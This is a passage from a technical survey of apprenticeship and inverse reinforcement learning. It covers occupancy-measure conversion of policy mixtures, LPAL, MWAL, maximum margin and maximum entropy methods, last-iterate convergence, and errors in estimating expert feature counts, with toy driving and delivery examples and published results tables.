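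Σ_a x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), with every x(s, a) ≥ 0.

α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Every occupancy measure satisfies these equations. Syed and colleagues also prove the converse. Take any non-negative numbers that satisfy the equations, and divide each x(s, a) by its state's total to get a policy. The numbers are then that policy's occupancy measure. The reason is that fixing the policy turns the constraints into a system of linear equations with only one solution when γ is below 1. The given numbers solve the system and so does the policy's occupancy measure, so the two must be equal.

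Because the constraints are linear, an average of solutions is also a solution, so the averaged numbers are the occupancy measure of the converted policy. The value of a policy is Σ R(s, a) x(s, a), so the converted policy has the same value as the mixture. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and action, even one that is not linear in the features.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the start state has two actions, "stay" and "go", where "go" leads to a state that the agent never leaves. Always staying gives 10 discounted visits to the start state, and going immediately gives 1. A mixture that picks each policy with probability 1/2 takes "stay" 5 discounted times and "go" 0.5 discounted times on average, for a total of 5.5 visits. The formula gives a probability of staying of 5/5.5, or about 0.91. An agent that stays with probability p makes 1 + 0.9p + (0.9p)² + … = 1/(1 −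 0.9p) discounted visits, which equals the mixture's 5.5 when p = 5/5.5.

Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would give p = 0.5 and only 1.8 visits. The simple average is wrong because an agent that is still in the start state after the first step must be following the policy that stays. The occupancy measures account for this by giving more weight to the policy that spends more time in the state.

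Individual runs of the converted policy still differ from the mixture's. Half of the mixture's runs leave at the first step and the other half never leave. The converted policy leaves at the first step in 9 per cent of runs, and fewer than 1 per cent of its runs stay for more than 50 steps. The standard deviation of the discounted number of visits is 4.5 for the mixture and 2.8 for the converted policy.

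On the toy road, however, the converted policy's runs have the same distribution as the mixture's, with the same large variation in return. The two policies in the matching mixture, always-right and always-middle, both start in the left lane but never visit the same lane after that. The converted policy therefore chooses randomly between the right and middle lanes when it is in the left lane, then stays in the lane it chose. The conversion preserves the mixture's occupancy measure, which may be quite different from the expert's, so converting the mixture that drives fast near pedestrians in half of its runs gives a policy that also has a true value of −5.

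### A single linear program

The flow constraints describe the occupancy measures of all stationary policies, so an algorithm can search over them directly instead of building up a mixture. Syed and colleagues' second algorithm, LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning), treats every x(s, a) as an unknown and solves

maximise B, subject to the flow constraints and B ≤ Σ φ_i(s, a) x(s, a) − μ_E,i for every feature i.

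LPAL maximizes B, the policy's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature. The maximum is v*, the value of Syed and Schapire's game. Dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair in the solution by the total for its state then gives a stationary policy. Like MWAL, LPAL assumes that the true weights are non-negative and add up to 1. It also needs a complete model of the environment.

Syed and colleagues compared the running times of LPAL, MWAL and MWAL-Dual, a version of MWAL with the conversion built in. In each round, MWAL-Dual solves the planning problem as a linear program, which also gives the occupancy measure. It averages these measures at the end. The table gives the average time in seconds each algorithm took, on grids with 64 regions, to find a policy with at least 95 per cent of the expert's value.

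| Grid | LPAL | MWAL with policy iteration | MWAL-Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 31 | 85 | 3,652 |
| 128 by 128 | 80 | 308 | 4,953 |
| 256 by 256 | 589 | 1,470 | 29,989 |

LPAL's speed advantage was much larger with many features. On a 48-by-48 grid with one feature per cell, LPAL took 11 seconds and MWAL with policy iteration took 1,402 seconds. MWAL-Dual took more than eight hours on the largest grid, probably because of the overhead of calling the solver in every round. A designer who wants a stationary policy can avoid this overhead by running the faster version of MWAL and converting its mixture afterwards, since the occupancy measure of a known policy can be found by solving a system of linear equations.

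The expert in these tests was optimal for the true reward. A second experiment, in a driving simulator, used experts who were each optimal for only one of three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Syed and colleagues then scored the learned policies under 10,000 randomly drawn sets of true weights. With the "fast" expert, LPAL averaged 8.84 and MWAL 9.83, against the expert's own 8.25. MWAL also beat LPAL by 1.5 and 1.6 with the other two experts. (The random weights apparently did not add up to 1, because the highest possible average would then have been about 6.7.)

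Syed and colleagues attribute LPAL's lower score to poor tie-breaking when several policies are better than the expert. The "fast" expert already has the highest possible total for speed, so no policy can beat it on every feature, and the best possible B is zero. Any policy that is equally fast and does no worse on the other two features also achieves B = 0. The linear program scores all of these policies equally, including the expert's own, and the solver may return any of them. MWAL's weights never reach exactly zero, so each of its policies includes any improvement in one feature that doesn't worsen another, which probably accounts for its higher score. A second linear program could break the ties by holding B at its maximum and maximising the sum of the advantages.

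### Maximum margin planning

Maximum margin planning avoids mixtures by learning one set of weights and leaving the behaviour to a planner. Its training data consist of maps, each with an example path. Ratliff and colleagues look for small weights w under which the example on each map satisfies

w·f(example) + ζ ≥ w·f(y) + L(y) for every path y.

Here f(y) is the total of each feature along path y, and L(y) is a loss, such as the number of cells on y that the example avoids. Each path must score at least L(y) less than the example, so a path with three such cells must score at least 3 less. The slack ζ allows violations but penalizes them. With no slack, the all-zero reward violates this constraint because it scores every path equally.

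In each round of training, a planner finds the path with the highest total of reward and loss. The algorithm then shifts the weights away from that path's feature totals and towards the example's. Adding the loss favours bad paths, so if the planner still chooses a path close to the example, it should do even better once the loss is removed.

Ratliff and colleagues tested whether the learned reward transfers to new maps, which a mixture cannot do. They trained the method on a single path in one region of a satellite image, then planned paths in a different region. The planned paths followed roads when the training path had followed a road, and kept to the trees when it had done so. In a second test, using laser measurements from a helicopter, the method planned better paths than either a classifier that predicted the next step or a cost function fitted to hand-labelled regions.

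The method does not guarantee that the learned policy matches the expert's value. Ratliff and colleagues consider the ability to match feature counts a strong assumption, and aim only to reproduce the demonstrated paths, whatever the underlying reward. If one set of weights satisfies the margin condition on every map without slack, they show that the total loss over a series of n maps grows no faster than √(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss per map tends to zero.

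No such weights exist for the expert on the toy road, who splits the time between two lanes. If the weights favour the right lane even slightly, a planner always drives in the right lane. Its counts of (9, 0) are 4.2 away from the expert's (6, 3).

### Maximum entropy

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning still matches the expert's counts, but it uses randomness within a single policy to do so. Ziebart and colleagues object that an arbitrary choice among the many distributions that match the counts may favour some paths for reasons that have nothing to do with the features. They therefore choose the probabilities P(ζ) of the paths ζ that maximise the entropy

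−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = μ_E.

In this formula f(ζ) is the total of each feature along the path, usually without discounting, and μ_E is the expert's average total. Entropy is highest when all paths are equally likely, so the solution departs from equal probabilities only as far as matching requires. Introducing a multiplier θ_i for each feature and setting the derivatives to zero gives

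P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. To fit θ, the algorithm repeatedly moves it in the direction of μ_E minus the counts that the current θ produces. When this difference reaches zero, the policy has the same value as the expert under every linear reward, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

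Suppose the delivery driver's day has eight hours, each spent with one of two customers, and the expert gives each customer four hours. The maximum entropy solution makes all 256 sequences of choices equally likely, which is the same as choosing the customer by a coin toss every hour. This policy leaves one customer with nothing on an average of 1 day in 128, whereas the mixture does so every day. It still varies more than the expert, because only 27 per cent of its days are split evenly.

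The method also provides a single reward, which a mixture lacks. If every step on the toy road counts equally, the right lane's weight must exceed the middle lane's by ln 2, or about 0.69, for the policy to choose the right lane twice as often. Both weights must be far above the left lane's, because the expert never drives there. If roadworks close the middle lane, replanning with the same weights keeps the car in the right lane nearly all the time. The expert would also stay there, unlike the mixture that came from rerunning Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

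The least committed behaviour can be unsafe if the reward is nonlinear. In the pedestrian example, the maximum entropy policy spends a quarter of its time in each of the four situations, including driving fast near people. Its true value is −2.5, halfway between those of the best and worst mixtures that match the expert. The method also assumes that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses, which may not describe a particular expert's errors well.

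When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues also assume that this randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Their approximation weights an action by the average exponential of the reward that follows. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, while another gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 1, but their weights are e ≈ 2.7 and (e² + 1)/2 ≈ 4.2. The policy therefore chooses the gamble 61 per cent of the time, as though the agent had some control over the outcome.

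Maximum causal entropy, a later version, avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) returns to the original model with an exact algorithm that learned better rewards than the approximate ones.

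Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on routes taken by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route. Maximum margin planning scored 75.3 per cent, and a model that always predicted the fastest route scored 72.4 per cent. The differences were statistically significant but not large. The test avoided the problem with random outcomes because the researchers treated each turn as leading to a known road.

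### Problems too large for a table

LPAL and the conversion formula need a number for every state-action pair, which is impossible if the state is a camera image or a set of continuous joint angles. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) instead gradually improves a single stochastic policy, such as a neural network.

1. Run the current policy π and estimate its feature counts μ(π).
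2. Set w to μ_E − μ(π), scaled to length 1. Under these weights, the expert outdoes the current policy by as much as possible.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that most increases its expected return under w·φ.
4. Return to step 1.

The projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm computes its weights in almost the same way, but from its running point instead of μ(π). It then solves a complete reinforcement learning problem and adds another policy to the mixture. Ho and colleagues instead update their current policy by one small step, so they only ever store one policy.

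Their method guarantees only a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters would bring the policy closer to the expert. The distance to the expert's counts is a convex function of the occupancy measure, so any local optimum in a search over occupancy measures is also a global one. But the occupancy measure is a nonlinear function of the policy, as the formula 1/(1 − 0.9p) showed in the stay-or-go example, so the distance may not be a convex function of the policy.

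This mattered little on grids small enough to compare with LPAL, which finds a global optimum. On 64-by-64 grids, the gradually improved policies performed at least 98 per cent as well as LPAL's. On a grid with 65,536 states, training them took about 4 minutes, while LPAL took 10 minutes on average.

Ho and colleagues also tried a more stable version of the algorithm on simulated highway driving, giving the policy 610 sensor readings. They reported that the policy resembled human driving both qualitatively and quantitatively, but its average speed was much closer to the human's for an aggressive style (148 versus 158 kilometres per hour) than for an evasive one (110 versus 150).

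The method in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* uses the same weights but estimates the feature counts differently. A neural network predicts the discounted feature totals that follow any state and action. The method can then estimate the current policy's counts from stored steps of earlier runs, including runs of older policies, without waiting for new runs to finish. It also learns the features, for example by training a network to predict the next state.

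On ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions, the method scored 16 per cent higher on average than competing methods. It did almost as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, while the adversarial methods did considerably worse. The choice of features still mattered, since random features worked well on the four-legged robot tasks but poorly on the others.

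These experiments did not test the method on the kind of expert that makes a mixture necessary. The demonstrations came from agents trained with TD3, an algorithm that produces deterministic policies, and the method's main versions also learn deterministic policies. A deterministic policy can copy another one, but none can match the expert on the toy road. The method's policy updates can also train stochastic policies, which could in principle match that expert.

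### The average policy and the last policy

Training by small steps does not always settle down, particularly if the reward changes gradually too, as it does in adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL. Suppose the delivery driver spends a share p of each day on customer A, and let u be how much more the current reward pays for time with A than with B. The expert's share is 0.5, so the expert's advantage is u(0.5 − p). In each round, the policy takes a step to reduce this advantage and the reward takes a step to increase it:

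new p = p + 0.1u, new u = u + 0.1(0.5 − p).

Starting from p = 0.6 and u = 0, the share falls past 0.5 to about 0.38, then rises to about 0.64 after 63 rounds, with each swing wider than the last. The average share over those 63 rounds is almost exactly 0.5, but the final policy is further from the expert than the first. If we instead set u to the current gap, 0.5 − p, in every round, the gap shrinks by a tenth per round. Successor feature matching calculates its weights from the current gap in a similar way, which helps to explain why it is easier to train.

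Many guarantees apply only to the average of the policies from each round, which theorists call iterates. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains why in a closely related problem, where an agent maximises one reward while keeping the totals of others above set minimums. The objective is linear in each player's choice, so the algorithm can fail to converge without averaging. The average is a mixture, which the paper converts to a stationary policy through its occupancy measure, as Syed and colleagues did.

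Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that people normally use the final policy in practice. Storing every policy takes a lot of memory, and a mixture satisfies the limits only on average, so the policy drawn for a particular run may violate them badly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) set out two standard inverse reinforcement learning procedures in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, and both return the policy with the lowest validation error. That rule would work in the example above, since the share passes close to 0.5 twice in each cycle. It would not help if each round solved for the best policy outright, because every policy would then serve only A or only B.

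Lu and colleagues obtain guarantees for the last iterate by adding entropy regularisation, a bonus for acting randomly, which gives each reward a single best policy. Without the bonus, several policies can be optimal for the same reward, and a tiny change in the reward can change the best policy drastically. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning also has a single best policy for each reward, so it does not need to average its policies. Lu and colleagues' fastest algorithm without an inner loop needs a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the permitted error ε takes about 11 times as many updates.

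Another solution is to use the average as the policy. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, show that this works in games where each player's payoff is linear in their own strategy and in the joint strategy of their opponents. The players run an ordinary learning algorithm in the background and play strategies close to its running average. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the idea to more general sets of strategies. Its error falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds.

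Imitation with a linear reward fits this description if we represent each policy by its occupancy measure. Playing the running average would then require applying Syed and colleagues' conversion in every round. This is feasible on a grid, but not for a neural network policy whose occupancy measure is too large to tabulate.

Treating each deterministic policy as a separate move in the game does not solve the problem. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proves an error bound for the strategies in use that is proportional to √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of moves and t is the number of rounds. For the 128 by 128 grid, d would be 4^16,384, the number of deterministic policies, so the bound would be useless.

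Recent theory of imitation learning still uses mixtures. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study an adversarial method that regularises both the policy and the reward. They prove that its error on the regularised objective falls roughly in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of training rounds and N is the number of demonstrations. Their algorithm returns an equal mixture of all K policies, as MWAL did in 2007, and the theorem gives no separate bound for the last policy alone.

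## Does matching the expert's feature counts show that the learned policy is good?

Matching feature counts shows that a policy earns about as much as the expert under every reward in the assumed class. For linear rewards whose weights have length at most 1, the distance between the policy's counts and the expert's is the largest possible performance gap. If the distance is 0.5, the policy earns at most 0.5 less than the expert under any reward in the class, and exactly 0.5 less under the reward whose weights have length 1 and point from the policy's counts toward the expert's. The distance does not limit the gap under rewards outside the class. For example, the imitator that drove fast near pedestrians had a distance of zero but lost 5 under such a reward.

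### How the guarantee depends on the class

Feature counts are a special case of what Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call moments. A moment is the expected total of some function of states and actions along a run. As in adversarial imitation, their learner plays against a discriminator, which searches a class F of functions for the one that best separates the expert from the learner. Over a run of T steps,

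performance gap ≤ max over f in F of (expert's total of f − learner's total of f).

This holds because the true reward is one of the functions in F, so the maximum over F is at least as large as the gap under the true reward. If no function in F separates the expert from the learned policy by more than ε per step, the gap is therefore at most εT. The argument fails if F does not contain the true reward.

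A learner that matches only the average of the expert's behavior can still fail. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) describes a simulated drone flight through a forest in which the expert avoided trees in many different ways. In one method, DAgger, the expert supplies actions for the states that the learner reaches. DAgger matched the average of these actions, and the drone flew straight into the first tree, because swerving left half the time and right the other half has the same average steering angle as not swerving. A version of DAgger that trained against a discriminator learned to swerve.

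A larger class makes closeness more informative, but also harder to achieve and measure. Sometimes the learner cannot measure it at all. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) considers an expert who acts on information hidden from the learner. The relevant moments depend on that information, so the learner cannot evaluate them or play the matching game directly.

Within the right class, comparing feature counts has an advantage over comparing actions, because feature counts include the consequences of mistakes. Suppose a road runs along a cliff, and at each step the learner steers over the edge with probability 0.001 and then stays at the bottom. The learner spends an average of 4.8 steps at the bottom over 100 steps, and 18.7 over 200 steps, almost four times as many. If we compare the learner's actions with the expert's only in states that the expert visited,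 the disagreement rate is 0.001 in both cases. A feature count for "at the bottom", measured on the learner's own runs, includes every step spent there.

Swamy and colleagues prove that this difference is general. The worst-case gap grows in proportion to T when the learner matches reward moments on its own runs, and in proportion to T² when it can only compare actions in the expert's states. Asking the expert for advice during training avoids the quadratic growth if the expert can recover quickly from any mistake. Abbeel and Ng therefore chose a good quantity to match for linear rewards, and the weaknesses are in how their algorithm uses it.

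### A test of the set of policies

In the max-margin version, t ≤ ε means that, for any allowed weights, at least one policy found so far scores at most ε below the expert. This condition applies to the set of policies as a whole. On the toy road, the margin reached zero once the set contained always-left, always-right and always-middle, whose distances from the expert's counts of (6, 3) are 6.7, 4.2 and 8.5 respectively. The algorithm stopped after adding always-middle, even though that policy is further from the expert than the arbitrary starting policy. If only the right lane has any value, the expert earns 6 and always-middle earns 0.

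The newest policy is often extreme because the algorithm chooses it to make up for what the earlier ones lack. The projection version has the same weakness, since its t measures the distance to a mixture, not to any single policy in it.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains why it helps to compare the expert with the whole set of policies. If the classifier had to separate the expert only from the latest policy, it and the learner could cycle forever. With the delivery driver's two customers, the process would alternate between the A-only and B-only policies without getting closer to the expert, while the test on the whole set ends it after two policies.

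Later descriptions are sometimes unclear about this. Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) write in *Show me what you want* that the algorithm stops when the current policy's behaviour is sufficiently close to the demonstrations. On the toy road, none of the 27 deterministic policies comes closer to the expert than 1.8, so with a tolerance of 1, testing only the current policy would never end the run, even though a suitable mixture was available after the second round.

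### What the driving distances leave out

A small distance can be hard to interpret even when it belongs to a single policy. For each driving style, Abbeel and Ng reported six of the fifteen features for the human driver and for the policy they selected. These features are the share of samples with a collision and the shares spent in each lane and on each verge. The distances below are calculated from those numbers.

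| Driving style | Distance over the six features | Collisions, human | Collisions, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.051 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Nasty | 0.187 | 0.1167 | 0.1332 |
| Right lane nice | 0.053 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.037 | 0.0600 | 0.0569 |
| Middle lane | 0.006 | 0.0600 | 0.0542 |

For the "nice" style, nearly all of the distance between the two sets of feature counts comes from lane choice. The learned policy spends 4.2 percentage points less time in the left lane than the expert and 2.5 points more in the middle lane. Collisions rise from 0.0000 to 0.0001 of samples, which accounts for about four millionths of the squared distance. At ten samples a second, a share of 0.0001 is one collision sample every 17 minutes (11 to 33, given the rounding). Most people would care far more about the collisions than about the lanes, particularly since avoiding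 collisions was the style's highest priority.

The "right lane nice" policy has a slightly larger distance and no recorded collisions. The "nasty" policy has by far the largest distance, so a ranking by distance would put it last. But the aim of that style was to hit as many cars as possible, and the policy hit them 14 per cent more often than the human did.

None of this contradicts the guarantee. Suppose the true weights are −0.999 on collisions and 0.001 on the right lane, which a linear reward allows. At face value, the printed numbers give the "nice" driver a reward of 0.00060 per step and the learned policy 0.00050, a loss of 16 per cent. The guarantee for a distance of 0.051 permits a loss of up to 0.051 per step, about 85 times the expert's total reward per step. When the reward depends mainly on a rare event, a tolerance that is small compared with the lane features can be far larger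 than the rewards themselves.

The stopping rule did not influence these policies either. Abbeel and Ng picked them by inspection after a fixed 30 rounds and had no true reward to check them against. Their grid experiment did have a true reward, but they plotted distance against the number of rounds and performance against the number of demonstrations, in separate graphs. They did not plot the distance at which a run stopped against the performance of the resulting policy.

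### Matching a bad expert

Syed and Schapire write that an apprentice that matches the expert's feature counts will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". Matching limits both how much worse and how much better than the expert the apprentice can be.

They demonstrated the problem in a driving simulator like Abbeel and Ng's, using one feature each for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The "fast" expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

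| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

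The projection algorithm reproduced both experts to the precision of the table, including 2.23 collisions a second, so it fully succeeded by its own standard of matching the expert's feature counts. MWAL's policy fails that standard. It drives at medium speed, which gives a speed feature of 3/4, while the slow expert's is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, this difference alone puts the two sets of counts 2.5 apart. A tolerance of 1 would therefore reject MWAL's policy, which never crashes, and accept the projection algorithm's, which crashes about twice a second.

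With the fast expert, MWAL kept the top speed and cut collisions by more than half. It could not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, because its guarantee must hold even if only speed matters. With the bad expert, it produced the same results as with no expert, so the features determined the outcome. Syed and Schapire obtain the no-expert version by setting the expert's feature counts to zero, which makes MWAL look for the policy with the best worst-case value.

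These improvements rely on MWAL's assumption that the designer knows the sign of each feature, here that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. If the demonstrator wants to hit cars, as in Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" style, MWAL's collision-free policy is a failure, and the projection algorithm's copy is what the demonstrator wanted.

The signs are easy to guess for these three features but less obvious for Abbeel and Ng's fifteen. A designer may not know whether time in the middle lane is good or bad, or whether a gap of five car lengths is better than one of three. Adding the negative of each doubtful feature, as described earlier, restores the two-sided guarantee. According to *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm will then copy "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration.

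### When the target is an estimate

So far we have assumed that the expert's feature counts are known exactly. In practice, the algorithm compares its policies with an estimate of those counts, so t measures the distance to the estimate, not to the true counts. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the estimate came from 1,200 samples of a single two-minute drive.

Two minutes of driving, or 1,200 samples, provide very little data about collisions. The smallest non-zero collision share that can be measured from them is about 0.0008, eight times that of the learned "nice" policy. A driver who collides at random once every 40 seconds on average still has a 5 per cent chance of finishing two minutes without a collision. The demonstration therefore cannot establish that the human drives more safely than the learned policy, although that is how the style is described.

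The lane shares are uncertain too. If the driver changes lanes about every ten seconds, two minutes contain only about twelve separate choices. If those choices are independent, an observed share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The learned policy's lane shares were all within 4.2 points of the estimate, so matching them more closely would mostly have meant reproducing chance variation in one drive.

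Boularias and Chaib-draa (2010), in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, found that the quality of learned policies is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature counts. They identified three faults in the usual method of averaging over demonstrations.

- A few demonstrations may give a very different average from the true one.
- Each demonstration ends after a fixed number of steps, while the learner's counts cover an infinite run.
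- The average makes no use of the transition probabilities, even when the learner knows them.

Because of the second fault, even the expert's own policy can appear not to match the expert's feature counts. Suppose a feature always equals 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. A demonstration of 50 steps gives the feature a discounted total of about 39.5, while its true count over an infinite horizon is 100. A learner with exactly the expert's policy would therefore appear to differ from the expert by about 60.

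Their remedy assumes that the expert is optimal and deterministic. It replaces the expert's estimated value with the value of the best policy that agrees with the expert in every state seen in the demonstrations. The learner can calculate this value exactly from the transition probabilities, so it also accounts for states that the expert never visited. Boularias and Chaib-draa applied the idea to maximum margin planning and LPAL, both described earlier. They tested it on grids in which one action in ten failed, with ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. The table gives the average reward per step for three of their six settings.

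| Setting | Expert | Margin planning, averaged counts | Margin planning, with remedy | LPAL, averaged counts | LPAL, with remedy | Copying nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16, 64 features | 0.528 | 0.000 | 0.525 | 0.026 | 0.435 | 0.520 |
| 24 by 24, 144 features | 0.592 | 0.012 | 0.525 | 0.040 | 0.443 | 0.588 |
| 24 by 24, 576 features | 0.310 | 0.097 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.281 |

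With averaged counts, both methods earned almost nothing. The experiments did not include Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, but the paper claims that any algorithm using the same averages would produce similar results. The remedy restored most of the expert's reward except when each cell had its own feature, because the demonstrations then contained no information about the rewards of unvisited cells. Copying the expert's action in the nearest known state did about as well as the expert on most of the grids, because neighbouring cells often have the same best action. It did poorly on two simulated racetracks, where this is not true.

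On the racetracks, when the car always started from the same position, a few demonstrations covered most of the states it could reach, and maximum margin planning did well with averaged counts. With random starting positions, the method did not learn a good policy.

In *Unbiased Efficient Feature Counts for Inverse RL*, Donahue, Crowe and colleagues study how to estimate the expert's feature counts from a few very long demonstrations. The usual estimate discounts every observation from the start of the recording. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 230 steps of a 3,000-step demonstration carry 90 per cent of the weight, so the remaining steps barely affect the estimate. Donahue and colleagues propose cutting the recording into segments, each starting where the expert passes through a possible starting state.

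In their first method, E-DLS, every segment runs to the end of the recording, and discounting restarts at the beginning of each segment. The second, E-SLS, ends each segment with probability 1 − γ at every step instead of discounting. A segment is then still running after t steps with probability γ^t, so its expected total equals the discounted total. Donahue and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if the recording is long enough.

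They compared these with the usual estimate and with LSTD-µ, an earlier method for small amounts of data, on a ten-state problem about swimming up a river. The results are averages over 200 recordings of 3,000 steps.

| Estimate | Error in feature counts | Return, max-margin algorithm | Return, LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual average | 4.91 | 2.51 | 2.30 |
| LSTD-µ | 2.94 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| E-DLS | 1.08 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
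| E-SLS | 1.17 | 3.05 | 3.23 |

The second row is the most relevant to the stopping rule. LSTD-µ's counts were 40 per cent closer to the truth than the usual average, yet they led to policies with about a third of the return. Donahue and colleagues suspect that its estimates for unvisited states caused this, but say that this needs further analysis. In principle, such a reversal can easily happen, because a small error in an important feature can change which policy looks best, while a large error in a feature with no weight has no effect.

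This evidence comes from one small problem, and the preprint describes it as limited. The preprint labels the errors above as sums of absolute differences, but it also reports larger Euclidean distances for the same errors. A Euclidean distance cannot exceed the sum of absolute differences, so the two labels are probably swapped. The four estimates rank the same under both measures.

### When no policy can reach the target

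An estimate of the expert's feature counts may be one that no policy can achieve. Suppose a delivery driver can serve customer B only when B's gate is open, which happens at random on half of all days. The gate is open on seven of the ten demonstrated days, and the expert serves B each time. The estimated share of days on which B is served is therefore 0.7, but no policy can achieve an expected share above 0.5. If the tolerance is less than 0.2, the algorithm never stops, even after finding a policy as good as the expert's.

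Abbeel and Ng recognise this in a footnote to their proofs. They prove convergence in full only for a target that some mixture of policies can reach. For other targets, their longer proof shows convergence to a small ball around the estimate, and more demonstrations reduce the error.

More demonstrations do not help if the expert can do something that the learner cannot. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, gives the example of a video game in which a human sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot. The classifier may then learn that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained on this rule may score very few points, even if it could match the human's score.

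Suppose the features are the score, from 0 to 1, and whether the player collects the star. The human always collects it and scores 0.8, so the target is (0.8, 1). The learner can achieve any score but can never collect the star, so the nearest point it can reach is (0.8, 0), at a distance of 1. From there, the algorithm sets the weights in the direction (0, 1), which rewards only the star. Every policy available to the learner earns zero reward under those weights, so the reinforcement learning step may return any of them, including one that scores zero.

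The margin therefore never falls below 1. If the tolerance is smaller than this, the algorithm keeps adding policies, which need not be good. The mixture closest to the target still has an average score of 0.8, so a designer who stops the algorithm and uses that mixture loses only the star. Using the latest policy instead may leave the designer with one that barely plays.

The post recommends changing the demonstration. The human inspects the classifier and then tries to score well without being recognised as human. If the classifier is linear, inspecting it may only require reading the weights. In this game, the human would stop collecting stars, and the classifier would have to find another difference. This makes the target reachable, but the human must work out which differences matter, and in harder problems a person may find it difficult to move as the learner would. The post suggests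 that an AI assistant could help, for example by carrying out the person's instructions to move to particular points.

### How practitioners decide when to stop

Gharbi and colleagues used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to design control software for swarms of 20 small robots. A user demonstrates where the robots should finish, for example gathered in a black circle or spread across an arena. The features measure each robot's distance from coloured regions and from its nearest neighbour. In every round, the algorithm produces a reward function, and a separate design program uses 10,000 simulation runs to find software that scores well on that function.

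They ended each design process after 50 rounds, without using the tolerance ε. They found no earlier literature to guide the choice, so they picked a number large enough to give the algorithm time to converge. They reported that the behaviour usually reproduced the demonstrations well after ten rounds, and that improvements were rare after 40. The last ten rounds used four million simulation runs across four missions with ten design processes each.

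They judged the results by watching the robots and by scoring them with objective functions that other researchers had already written for the same missions. By these measures, the swarms did about as well in simulation as those from two methods that had optimised the objective functions directly, which is encouraging evidence for feature matching. In two missions, the objective function also rewarded robots for arriving quickly. The demonstrations showed only final positions, but the learned software was no worse in those missions.

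The learned weights would have been a poor guide to the policy's quality. In the mission that required robots to spread out while avoiding three forbidden areas, the learned reward favoured having robots close to those areas. Scores on the objective function showed that the swarms still performed satisfactorily, apart from two outliers. Gharbi and colleagues acknowledge that this check is possible only for missions that already have an objective function. Most people who use inverse reinforcement learning do so because they don't have one.

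### Learning from many like-minded teachers

In at least one setting, the average behaviour is provably a sensible target. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia) considers n teachers who each hold a slightly different version of the same underlying values. Teacher i has the weights w_i = w* + η_i, where w* is the vector of true weights and η_i is random noise. Each teacher follows a policy that is optimal for their own weights, and the learner observes one run of L steps from each. The learner aims to do well under w*.

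Their first theorem compares the learner with the uniform mixture, which picks one of the teachers' policies at random for each run. Assume that all d features lie between −1 and 1 and that w* has length at most 1. If the learner's feature counts are within ε/3 of the average over the observed runs, and

n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) and L ≥ log_{1/γ}(3√d / ((1 − γ)ε)),

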